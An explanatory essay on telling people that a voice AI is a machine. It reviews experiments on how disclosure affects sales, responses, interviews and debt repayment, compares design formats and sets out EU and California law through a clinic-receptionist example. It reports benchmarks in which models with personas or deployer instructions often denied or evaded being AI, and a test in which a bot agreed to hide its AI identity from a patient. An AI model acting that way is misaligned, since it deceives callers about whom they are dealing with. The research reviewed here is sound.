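The size of the fall suggests that few of the buyers in the undisclosed group had recognized the machine. If customers who worked it out for themselves bought as rarely as those who heard the announcement, they would have made up less than about a fifth of the buyers. The judges in the speech version of the Turing test were much better at recognizing machines, but they were looking for them.

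Customers who were told they were talking to a chatbot were curt, ended the call sooner and thought it less knowledgeable and less empathetic. According to the Fox School of Business' *Chatbots can help improve sales…provided you don’t reveal it’s a chatbot* (2020), customers have no problem being rude once they know they are talking to a bot. Since the same chatbot had matched proficient salespeople when customers didn't know what it was, Luo and colleagues attribute the lost sales to how people perceive machines rather than to a lack of competence.

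Later disclosure reduced sales less. Customers told after a purchase had already bought, so the group told after the conversation is more informative. If those customers had not yet decided, they made their decision knowing the same fact as customers told at the start. Early disclosure may therefore reduce sales largely by changing the conversation, since a customer who is curt and hangs up early hears less of the offer. Customers told late may also have already made up their minds and not reconsidered.

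Previous experience with AI weakened the effect too. Many more people have that experience now than in 2019, so the same announcement might cost a company fewer sales today.

### Finding a driver for a load

Xu, Dai and Yan (2026), in *Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design*, found a smaller effect among 11,000 truck drivers registered with YunYou Freight, a Chinese platform that matches drivers with loads. A voice chatbot called each driver, named a load and a route, and asked whether the driver could take the load. In some calls, the chatbot introduced itself as the company's AI customer service. Some calls included interjections such as "well" and "mm-hmm", fillers such as "so, um", or both.

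Disclosure reduced the probability of a response by about 11 percentage points, from roughly 85 to 74 percent. Drivers heard the announcement only after picking up, so a "response" presumably means that they replied to the caller, not just that they picked up. The table uses the full results in Xu and colleagues' online appendix to compare four versions of the call, showing the change in percentage points from a plain voice without disclosure.

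| Version of the call | Drivers who responded | Drivers who intended to accept |
|---|---|---|
| Plain voice, disclosed | −11.1 | +0.8 |
| Interjections and fillers, undisclosed | +7.3 | +13.3 |
| Interjections and fillers, disclosed | +1.8 | +15.0 |

The 0.8 and 1.8 could be due to chance. So with the plain voice, disclosure made drivers less likely to respond but did not detectably change how many were willing to take the load. The second column seems to count every driver, including those who didn't respond. If so, most of the drivers who dropped out at the announcement would probably have turned the load down anyway.

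When the chatbot used interjections and fillers, disclosing that it was a machine reduced responses by only about half as much. Fillers alone worked best, raising the share of willing drivers by almost 20 percentage points. Xu and colleagues think the human touches increased trust, and report that drivers told the more human-sounding chatbot more about themselves. After YunYou adopted the changes, 572 drivers responded more often than before, but that comparison had no control group, and other things may have changed in the meantime.

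The 80 percent figure is a relative fall in purchases, while the 11 percent figure is a fall in percentage points. If one customer in ten bought a loan when there was no disclosure, an 80 percent fall would be a drop of eight points, which is less than the drop in drivers' responses. But buying a loan is more like being willing to take a load than like responding, and disclosure made no detectable difference to drivers' willingness to take a load.

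The difference may come from the purpose of the calls. Drivers make their living from loads and had signed up with the platform, and the chatbot told those who asked about money that someone would discuss the price later. The machine that spoke to the loan customers was meant to close a sale, so they had more reason to care whether it understood their circumstances.

The wording may also have weakened the disclosure's effect on drivers. In the sample calls, the chatbot says "AI customer service" and then claims to be "the dispatcher". Some drivers may have missed the first phrase or thought a person had taken over. Neither experiment varied the request or the wording of the disclosure, so these explanations remain guesses.

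### Job interviews and overdue debts

In a larger experiment, nearly everyone stayed on the line. *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) covers 70,884 applications for customer service jobs in the Philippines. A recruitment firm randomly assigned 67,056 of them to an interview with a person, an interview with a voice agent called Anna AI, or a choice between the two. Anna AI disclosed at once that it was artificial. It also told applicants that a human recruiter would review the interview and make the decision.

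About 5 percent of applicants in the AI group ended the interview because they did not want to talk to an AI. Another 7 percent of the interviews failed for technical reasons. Even so, 9.73 percent of applicants in the AI group received a job offer, compared with 8.70 percent in the human group. Applicants accepted offers at similar rates, 92 percent after an AI interview and 94 percent after a human one.

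This experiment shows that most people will go through with a conversation of 10 to 20 minutes after learning that the other party is a machine, at least when they want something from it. Applicants risked losing a job if they hung up, whereas the loan customers risked losing only an offer they hadn't asked for. The promise that a human would make the decision may also have reassured applicants. The experiment can't show what effect disclosure had, because every applicant who talked to the AI heard the announcement.

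When applicants could choose between an AI and a human interviewer, 78 percent chose the AI. That figure may overstate their enthusiasm, because the AI called those who had not chosen in time, explained how it worked and then asked which interviewer they wanted. Even so, it is hard to reconcile with a general dislike of machines. Applicants with lower test scores were more likely to choose the AI, and in a survey afterwards 3.3 percent of those interviewed by the AI reported gender discrimination, compared with 6.0 percent of those interviewed by a person. Some may have chosen the AI because they expected it to judge them less harshly. If so, they were acting on the knowledge that it was a machine, even though that knowledge made them more willing to talk.

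In debt collection, knowing that the caller was a machine seems to have made people take it less seriously. Choi and colleagues studied a Chinese lender that randomly assigned some overdue debts to AI callers for the first few days and others to human callers throughout. Borrowers could easily tell that the AI's voice was synthetic. On the first call they answered, they were no more likely to hang up on the AI within ten seconds, but the share who promised to pay was 21 percentage points lower. Those who did promise were less likely to follow through. A month later, long after people had taken over the calls, the lender had still collected 0.8 percentage points less from the AI group, and most of that gap remained after a year.

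Choi and colleagues suggest that people feel less bound by a promise to a machine. A machine probably can't be disappointed in a borrower, but she owes the money to the lender whoever calls, so that gives her no reason to break her promise. If she thinks it does, she is aware that the caller is a machine but draws the wrong conclusion from that.

The AI was also a less skilled caller, which may account for part of the gap. Its conversations were 31 seconds shorter on average, and an upgrade in 2021 noticeably improved its results. To isolate the effect of knowing that the caller was a machine, the researchers would have needed an AI that some borrowers mistook for a person.

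Newer field studies are less likely to include a group that isn't told it is talking to a machine. In *Selling in the Wild* (2026), a randomized study of AI sales agents on company websites, both agents identified themselves as AI in the greeting, as the law now often requires. The results show how well a disclosed agent sells, but not how much disclosure reduces its sales.

### What stays the same after disclosure

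"Um" and "mm-hmm" still influenced YunYou's drivers after the chatbot had introduced itself as AI. In the disclosed calls, these fillers raised responses by about 13 points and willingness to take the load by about 14, and the second gain was almost the same as in the undisclosed calls. If the fillers had worked only by making drivers think that a person was calling, disclosure should have removed most of the benefit. This fits Nass's finding that people kept responding socially to synthetic voices after being shown that the voices were artificial. However, Xu and colleagues do not report whether drivers took in the announcement, which weakens this evidence.

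A filler may also help for reasons unrelated to seeming human. It slows the speaker down and gives a driver on a noisy road an extra moment to follow the names of two distant districts. Replacing the filler with a silent pause of the same length would test this.

The job interviews contain signs of both sorts. Applicants said the AI valued their time about as much as human recruiters did, although that may only mean that the interview was efficient. They also rated the conversation as less natural, asked the AI fewer questions, and used fewer backchannels such as "mm-hm". Backchannels encourage a speaker, and a machine needs no encouragement, so applicants may have used fewer because they remembered they were talking to one. The AI's regular turn-taking may instead have left fewer openings for them. The ratings come from the 14 percent of invited applicants who completed the survey, but Jabarian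 and Henkel took the other measures from interview transcripts.

Telling people what a chatbot is trying to do may be more useful than telling them it is a machine. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) describes a text experiment in which a chatbot discussed policy with people and tried to persuade them. One group saw a label saying that it was AI, a second group was also told that it aimed to persuade them, and a control group saw neither disclosure. In the control group, 98 percent said afterwards that they had been talking to an AI chatbot, so people had little to learn from the label. Almost 30 percent of the control group also remembered seeing a label, although none had appeared. Disclosing the intent to persuade, which people were less likely to know about, made the chatbot less persuasive.

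Warning people about an AI's motive does not always work either. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) reports a shopping experiment in which 61 percent of people chose a sponsored product when the AI had instructions to promote it, compared with 22 percent when they used ordinary search. Explicit labels did little to protect them. When the researchers later explained the whole experiment, sales fell by 5 percentage points among people who had seen the labels, about as much as among people who had seen none. The labels had apparently not made clear what the AI was doing.

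Both experiments used text. There is no obvious reason a voice would make the motive easier to notice, and a listener has no label to look at while the machine talks.

### Repeated reminders

An announcement at the start may be enough for a one-minute call, but someone who talks to a companion chatbot every evening might need reminding. States including New York and California have moved to require regular reminders that chatbots are not human.

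Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo argued in a February 2026 opinion paper that reminding people they are talking to a chatbot may not work and could do harm. The University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* sets out their case.

1. Reminder policies assume that users become attached because they lose sight of the fact that the chatbot is not human.
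2. Several studies have found that people in relationships with chatbots know this and become strongly attached anyway.
3. People often confide in a chatbot because it isn't human and won't judge or mock them. Confiding makes them feel closer to it, so a reminder could strengthen the attachment.
4. A lonely user may hear the reminder as news that even her one source of support is not a person. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo warn that in extreme cases this could contribute to suicidal thoughts.

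The researchers do not oppose all reminders, and they expect them to do less harm in less emotional conversations. Michigan State University (2026) reports that the researchers want studies of how to phrase reminders and how reminders affect emotional dependence.

The second step is weaker than it looks, because users can know that a companion is software without thinking about it, and a reminder is meant to make them think about it. Studies that ask users what they are talking to cannot rule out that they would be less attached if they thought about the answer more often.

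*Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (2026), which draws on Reddit posts, describes a user who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with an AI companion over more than a year. After an update made the companion less warm and more distant, the user felt rejected and manipulated, grieved for it, and stopped using it altogether. The user had known that it was not human, but this had not prevented the attachment. However, the user was reacting to a change in how the companion behaved. A reminder that it is a machine might hurt much less if its behavior stayed the same.

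The argument about lonely users also depends on how much the chatbot helps them. UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* describes a two-week trial with 296 new university students. Those who texted another student each day became less lonely, while those who chatted with a supportive AI did no better than those who wrote one sentence in a journal. Osmonbekov's *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (2026) describes a four-week experiment with more than 12,000 French adults that found chatbot conversations may leave people feeling lonelier. If the comfort is that slight, the average user loses little when a conversation is interrupted.

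Average results don't rule out harm to the most isolated people, though. A first-year student can text other students, but someone with nobody else might lose the comfort and have nothing to replace it.

Nobody seems to have published a randomized trial of repeated reminders in spoken conversation. Such a trial could assign established users to receive reminders or none and track their loneliness, dependence and contact with other people for several months, with clinicians ready to step in. Until one is done, the argument against reminders gives good reason to avoid blunt ones when a user is distressed, but much less reason to drop them when someone is asking for investment advice.

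### Awareness or dislike

When purchases fall after disclosure, customers may be weighing a relevant fact that they had missed, or they may not want to deal with a machine, whatever it is offering. Only the first explanation would mean that disclosure restored awareness that the voice had eroded.

Dislike seems to explain the loan experiment better. Every group got the same offer, and customers thought the chatbot less knowledgeable even though it had sold as well as the best salespeople. But some of their resistance was sensible. Machines can make thousands of calls very cheaply, so an unexpected machine caller is more likely than a person to be a nuisance or a fraud. Customers may also have disliked the announcement as an opening line, just as a salesperson might lose sales by first admitting to reading from a script.

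Researchers could separate the explanations by varying the reason the caller gives for buying. Half the customers would hear a fact they can check, such as an interest rate that they also have in writing. The rest would hear a recommendation based on the speaker's feelings, such as "I really feel this is the right one for you". Learning that the caller is a machine gives customers a reason to discount the feeling but not the written rate. The table uses invented numbers to show how many customers out of 100 might accept in each case.

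| | Checkable fact | Speaker's feeling |
|---|---|---|
| No announcement | 50 | 50 |
| Announcement, if it restores awareness | 50 | 20 |
| Announcement, if people dislike machines | 20 | 20 |

A mixture of the two would lower both columns, but it would lower the second more. The study should use volunteers and small stakes, because some participants would hear a machine claim to have a feeling without knowing it was a machine. It should also include human callers who open with an equally awkward admission, to measure how many sales are lost because of the awkward opening alone.

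This would show how people who didn't know the voice was a machine act once they find out. To test users who already know, the researchers would tell everyone at the start, then remind a random half just before the decision. The other half would hear a neutral notice of the same length, for example that the call will end in two minutes. If the reminder revived a dislike of machines, it should lower acceptance of both kinds of recommendation. If it affected only acceptance of the recommendations based on feeling, those listeners had probably stopped thinking about the machine since the announcement. Running the study with both a lifelike voice and a robotic one would show whether listeners forget sooner when the machine sounds like a person.

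## How spoken disclosure can be designed and what the law requires

Most of the callers in those experiments who learned they were talking to a machine found out from a single sentence. Designers can also have the system repeat that sentence, answer truthfully when a caller asks what it is, sound like a machine throughout the call, or include a hidden mark in its audio that software can detect.

An invented case can help compare them. A clinic installs an AI receptionist with a lifelike voice. It answers the phone, books appointments, explains how to prepare for a blood test and calls patients the day before a visit. A 79-year-old man calls to change his appointment, and halfway through the call his daughter joins on speakerphone.

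### Why speech is a hard case

A chat window can show the words "AI assistant" beside every message, but a caller hears the notice once, perhaps while distracted, and can't scroll back to it. If the automated receptionist is full-duplex, meaning it can listen while it speaks, the caller can also cut the notice off by starting to talk. The designer can have the system finish the sentence anyway or repeat it at the next pause, but either makes the conversation a little less smooth.

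His daughter missed the notice altogether. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), which interpret the EU's AI Act, count the first interaction separately for each person. The Commission also wants the notice repeated later, if possible, where people are likely to miss the beginning. An AI receptionist can't see who is in the room, but it would be sensible for it to repeat the notice when it hears a second voice on the line.

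If the AI transfers a caller to a nurse and the nurse transfers him back, he can no longer rely on the disclosure at the start of the call to know whom he is talking to. The Commission recommends repeating the disclosure in longer conversations, especially after an interruption or a change in the AI's role.

Wording matters more in a spoken disclosure because listeners cannot reread it. The Commission considers a generic reference to an "assistant" too ambiguous, and a clinic's assistant could be a person. YunYou's chatbot used a similarly ambiguous term when it called itself "the dispatcher".

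### Five formats

| Format | Sense of awareness it can serve | Who has to act | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening statement | Recognition | The company running the line | Callers miss it, talk over it or forget it |
| Periodic reminder | Attention | The company running the line | Callers stop noticing it, or it upsets them |
| Answer on request | Recognition, and attention if the user wants to check | The model's developer and the caller | The caller never asks, or the system evades or lies |
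| Machine-like sound | Recognition, perhaps attention | Whoever supplies the voice | Callers dislike it or get used to it, and criminals leave it out |
| Inaudible watermark | None during an ordinary call | The developer and whoever runs the detector | Nobody checks, or the voice has no mark |

None of these formats directly helps users apply the knowledge that they are talking to a machine. The man can know that the receptionist is a machine and still not realize that it may mishear the name of his medicine, or that the call may leave a transcript. A notice that includes such facts, for example "I'm an AI system, and I can't judge whether a symptom is urgent," may help him more than the label alone. In the earlier text experiment, for instance, disclosing a chatbot's aim made it less persuasive.

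### Opening statements and reminders

An opening statement takes little effort and reaches callers who wouldn't think to ask. But it relies on the company to include it, and the loan experiment shows why a company might prefer not to. Gausen and colleagues add that a well-meaning company may include the notice on its website but forget it on its telephone line. Regulators may have no central platform where they can check.

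Reminders can help users stay aware that they are talking to a machine, though their effects in spoken conversation are still untested. Designers can have them appear at fixed intervals or after particular events. Axios' *California's next AI chatbots fight* (2025) reports that California's law on companion chatbots uses a fixed interval, requiring platforms to remind minors every three hours that the chatbot isn't human and that they should take a break. Few conversations probably last that long, judging by how little the adults in the four-week ChatGPT trial used it each day.

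Reminders could be tied to events in the call, so that callers hear them when it matters that they are talking to a machine. The clinic's receptionist might give one when a caller starts to describe chest pain, but say nothing more about itself to someone who only wants to move an appointment. This would also reduce the risk that callers stop listening to the notice, which the Commission compares to the "banner blindness" of people who no longer notice warnings on websites. But the system would have to detect the change of subject, and it could miss a symptom that the caller mentions in passing.

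### Answers on request

Gausen and colleagues propose "disclosure by design," in which a system says it is an AI whenever a user directly asks. They distinguish a system's identity from its role, so an AI receptionist at a clinic could truthfully answer yes to "Are you the receptionist?" but not to "Are you a human?" Users who enjoy role-play could continue without interruptions and check when they wanted to. Because the behavior is built into the model, it should also work on a telephone line whose owner hasn't added a notice.

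To find out whether models already behaved this way, they asked six models 20 versions of the question under 35 sets of instructions, repeating each combination ten times, for 7,000 text cases per model. They also tested two of the models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Hume's EVI, with spoken versions of the questions in six synthetic voices, for 42,000 cases per model.

When their instructions only told them to be a helpful assistant, most models almost always disclosed that they were AI, though EVI did so much less often. When given a simple persona, such as a name and an age, most of the text models disclosed less than 50 percent of the time. GPT-4o disclosed more often in voice than in text, while EVI showed no consistent pattern. Deployers could also suppress disclosure through their instructions, and adding a rule in favor of disclosure did not reliably prevent this.

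The persona result is the most worrying for honest companies. A clinic that names its AI receptionist Jane and tells it to be friendly may, without meaning to deceive anyone, make it less likely to answer truthfully when a caller asks whether it is a machine.

These models are now old. *RealityTest* (2026), a later benchmark from the same institute, covers 17 text models and six speech models. Its questions came from real people, and each model played a role, such as a bank's customer service agent, with no instructions about disclosure. When people asked directly, the text models disclosed in 8 to 92 percent of cases and the speech models in 10 to 57 percent. Newer models did not always disclose more often. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 reached 86 percent in text, compared with 13 percent for GPT-4o, but Google's recent models were among the lowest in both formats.

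Four models took both tests, and all of them disclosed that they were AI 1 to 10 percentage points less often in speech than in writing. The spoken and written questions differed, so this doesn't show that speech caused the drop. GPT-4o disclosed more often in voice than in text in the earlier test, which is also evidence against a general rule that speech reduces disclosure. Neither benchmark covers GPT-Live, so the figures can't show how current full-duplex systems behave.

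How a person asked affected disclosure more than which model answered. In speech, differences between questions accounted for 37 percent of the variation, and differences between models for 10 percent. Two callers could therefore get different answers from the same AI receptionist if they worded the same question differently or had different accents.

Many people don't ask whether they are talking to an AI. To collect the questions, the researchers gave 784 people from 49 countries imaginary conversations and asked what they would say next to find out. Only 31 percent of the responses were direct questions. Another 18 percent probed the speaker's personal life, such as "Are you married?", and 37 percent contained no explicit test, partly because some people misunderstood the task. Direct questions were least common in dating, social media and financial scam scenarios, where a false answer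 could do the most harm. Ordinary callers, who haven't been told to find out, would presumably ask even less often.

Gausen and colleagues accept that their proposal can't help people who never think to ask, such as a parent who hears a cloned child's voice demanding a ransom. They also considered a standard safe phrase that would make any system identify itself, but rejected it because people would have to know the phrase, and attackers would know which words to train a model to ignore.

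### Voices that sound like machines

Schneier and Raghavan (2025), in *AIs and Robots Should Sound Robotic*, want the voice itself to carry the notice. They propose that all talking AIs and robots use a ring modulator, a device that once made actors playing robots sound mechanical. It multiplies the voice by a steady tone. When it multiplies two pure tones with frequencies f and g, it produces their difference and their sum:

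cos(2πft) × cos(2πgt) = ½ cos(2π(f − g)t) + ½ cos(2π(f + g)t)

A voice with a pitch of 200 hertz has components at about 200, 400, 600 hertz and so on. A 30-hertz tone splits each of these into a pair, at 170 and 230, 370 and 430, and 570 and 630. The components are no longer evenly spaced, so the voice sounds harsh and metallic, but the words and their rhythm remain.

Schneier and Raghavan want a signal that works in any language and in a clip as short as a second. The daughter who joined the clinic's call late would hear it at once, and neither she nor her father would have to ask whether they were talking to a machine. Because the sound is continuous, it might also keep reminding callers that the voice is a machine's, unless they got used to it.

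It would probably help less with application, because the flatter voice in the diagnosis study did not detectably change how often people followed the advice.

An obvious objection is that such voices are unpleasant to listen to. One of Schneier and Raghavan's readers called them "rather… grating". A blind person who listens to synthetic speech all day would have more reason to complain, and someone with poor hearing might find the words harder to follow.

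A rule for all synthetic voices would also affect people who need a computer to speak for them. Their listeners would hear a machine even though a person was choosing the words. The European Commission avoids a similar problem by exempting such assistive voices from its rules on machine-readable marks. A rule about sound could make the same exception, but some of these people would then have to explain why their synthetic voices sounded human.

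Criminals would leave the modulator out. Schneier and Raghavan reply that people can evade any security standard, and that most AI voices will come from large companies' services. This is a good answer for calls from clinics and restaurants, but not for ransom calls. The standard might help criminals, because people who had learned to expect a buzz from machines would find a voice without one more convincing.

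Designers can also make a system less like a person without distorting its voice. In *Examining Humanness as a Metaphor to Design Voice User Interfaces* (2024), Desai, Dubiel and Leiva compared human and non-human roles with 240 participants. People found a "doctor" more enjoyable and likeable than a "health encyclopedia", but their views of a "financial advisor" and a "calculator" did not differ significantly.

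The study measured what people liked, not whether they remembered they were talking to a machine. It suggests that patients may like a clinic's receptionist less if it seems less human, though booking an appointment may be more like using a calculator than seeing a doctor. Calling the system "the appointment line" instead of Jane might also avoid some of the loss of disclosure that comes with a human persona, but that needs testing.

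### Inaudible watermarks

In July 2026 OpenAI adopted Google DeepMind's SynthID watermark for audio. An audio watermark is a pattern in the sound that people can't hear but a detector can find. It can help a journalist check a suspicious recording or a bank investigate a disputed call.

A watermark doesn't help the man talking to the clinic, because he has no detector running. He would have to know that detectors exist, get the right one, feed the call into it and understand the result, all during the conversation. Gausen and colleagues report that detecting synthetic speech in live audio is still an open problem, because the detector has to be fast and inexpensive to run. The watermark also has to survive the compression that telephone networks apply to sound.

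A telephone company could in principle check each call for a watermark and show a warning on the handset. The watermark would then help people recognize a machine indirectly, through the company's warning. A missing warning would prove little, since a criminal could use a model that adds no watermark. If people took the lack of a warning to mean that the caller was human, the system could make them easier to fool.

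### The European Union

Article 50 of the AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. Its first paragraph requires providers of AI systems that interact directly with people to design them so that those people learn they are dealing with an AI. The notice must be clear and distinguishable and come no later than the first interaction. A breach can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two.

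The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act in July. It postponed many rules for high-risk systems, as the National Law Review reports, but not this one. The European Commission published its guidelines on 20 July. They aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final interpretation.

If the clinic is in Dublin and buys its receptionist from a software company that sells the product under the company's own name, the software company is the provider. The clinic would be the provider if it had the system built and ran it under its own name.

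The provider need not give notice if it is obvious to a reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect person that they are talking to a machine. The Commission limits this exception to cases where there is almost no doubt. The more human the voice sounds, the less obvious the machine is. People's general awareness that AI systems exist is not enough, and a provider can't rely on the exception if the system's users include vulnerable people for whom the machine is less obvious. The clinic's callers include old and ill people, so the receptionist has to give notice.

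The Commission considers one prominent notice sufficient in most cases, but not a tone or watermark alone. An opening such as "This is the clinic's AI system, not a person" should therefore be enough for a call about an appointment. The Commission thinks reminders are likely to be necessary in riskier settings, such as health advice and conversations with elderly people. When the 79-year-old man asks whether he can take his tablets before the blood test, the receptionist should probably repeat the notice.

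The Commission also expects systems to disclose whenever someone asks what they are, and whenever the conversation suggests that a person is confused about this. This goes further than disclosure by design. If the man asks the receptionist whether she has had a busy morning, he may well believe he is talking to a woman, even though he hasn't asked whether she is a machine. Judging by the speech models in *RealityTest*, a company can't assume that a model will meet even the simpler requirement, disclosing when asked, without extra work.

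When the AI receptionist calls a patient, the Commission's guidance on AI agents also applies, and the system should disclose that it is an AI and on whose behalf it is calling. If the clinic has cloned the voice of its former human receptionist, the Act's rule on deep fakes may also require the clinic itself to disclose that the voice is artificial.

Article 50 separately requires providers to mark synthetic audio in a machine-readable form. Providers of systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply. The Commission allows an exception for live audio if marking isn't technically feasible, nobody records or stores the audio, and listeners know it comes from an AI. A clinic that records its calls could not use this exception.

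An AI system need not announce itself if researchers develop and use it only to study whether people can tell an AI from a human in conversation, though ethical standards and data protection law still apply. Article 50 therefore does not prevent the telephone experiments that would test recognition without a warning.

### California and US federal law

If the clinic were in Sacramento, the answer would depend on what the call was about and who placed it.

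California's 2018 bot law makes it illegal to mislead someone online into thinking a bot is human in order to deceive them into a purchase or influence their vote. A company that clearly discloses the bot is not liable. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 410* (2025), "online" means a public-facing website, web application or digital application. An ordinary telephone call to the clinic seems to fall outside that definition, and changing an appointment would probably not count as a deceptive sale.

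The committee was analyzing a bill that would have required bots, whatever their purpose, to identify themselves as bots before any interaction and to answer questions about their identity truthfully. It cited a test by *WIRED* in which a customer service bot, playing a dermatology office, agreed to hide from a patient that it was an AI. The bill passed the Assembly by 77 votes to 2, but a Senate committee held it in August 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA AB410* (2025).

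The California Legislature's companion chatbot law, *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), requires a clear notice if a reasonable person would otherwise believe the chatbot was human. It covers systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship. According to Skadden's *New California 'Companion Chatbot' Law* (2025), the law excludes chatbots that companies use solely for customer service, as well as stand-alone devices that don't sustain relationships or elicit emotional responses. The receptionist is therefore exempt, but might not be if the clinic also let it chat with lonely patients every evening.

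Axios reports that the reminders for minors depend on the platform actually knowing that the user is a minor. A child who listens to a bedtime story on a parent's account may never hear one. LegiScan's *CA SB1119* (2026) lists another children's safety bill that would amend the same part of the law. The bill passed the Assembly on 31 August 2026 and went back to the Senate, so the requirements may have changed since.

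The California Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence in Health Care Services* is closer to the receptionist's work because it covers clinics. It requires a disclaimer when a clinic uses generative AI for messages about a patient's clinical information. According to FindLaw's text of the law, an audio system has to speak the disclaimer at both the start and the end, and the clinic has to explain how to reach a human. The second notice would reach the daughter who joined late, but only after she had heard the advice. The instructions for reaching a person also help with application, because they give callers a way to act on knowing that they are talking to a machine.

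But the law does not count appointment scheduling or billing as clinical information, so the man could change his appointment without hearing a disclaimer. If he then asked about his test results, the law would apply, and it would be too late to give the disclaimer at the start of the call. The simplest way for the clinic to comply is to open every call with the disclaimer.

Other rules apply when the clinic places the call. In February 2024, the US Federal Communications Commission ruled that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991. That law generally requires the recipient's prior consent to calls using such voices, with exceptions such as emergencies. A patient who gave the clinic a number for appointment reminders has probably consented. Federal rules also require an artificial-voice message to name the business responsible at the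 start, but the patient doesn't learn from this that the voice is a machine's.

California has an older rule for machines that dial numbers and play recordings. A person must speak first, ask whether the recipient consents to hear the recording, and say so if it uses an artificial voice. The rule refers to prerecorded messages, so it is unclear whether it covers an automated receptionist that composes each sentence as it speaks.

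None of these specific disclosure rules clearly covers the most ordinary case in Sacramento, a patient who calls a clinic and books an appointment with an AI receptionist she believes is a woman. If the receptionist told her it was human, California's general law against fraudulent business practices might apply. If it only sounded human and she never asked, the law probably wouldn't require the clinic to correct her.
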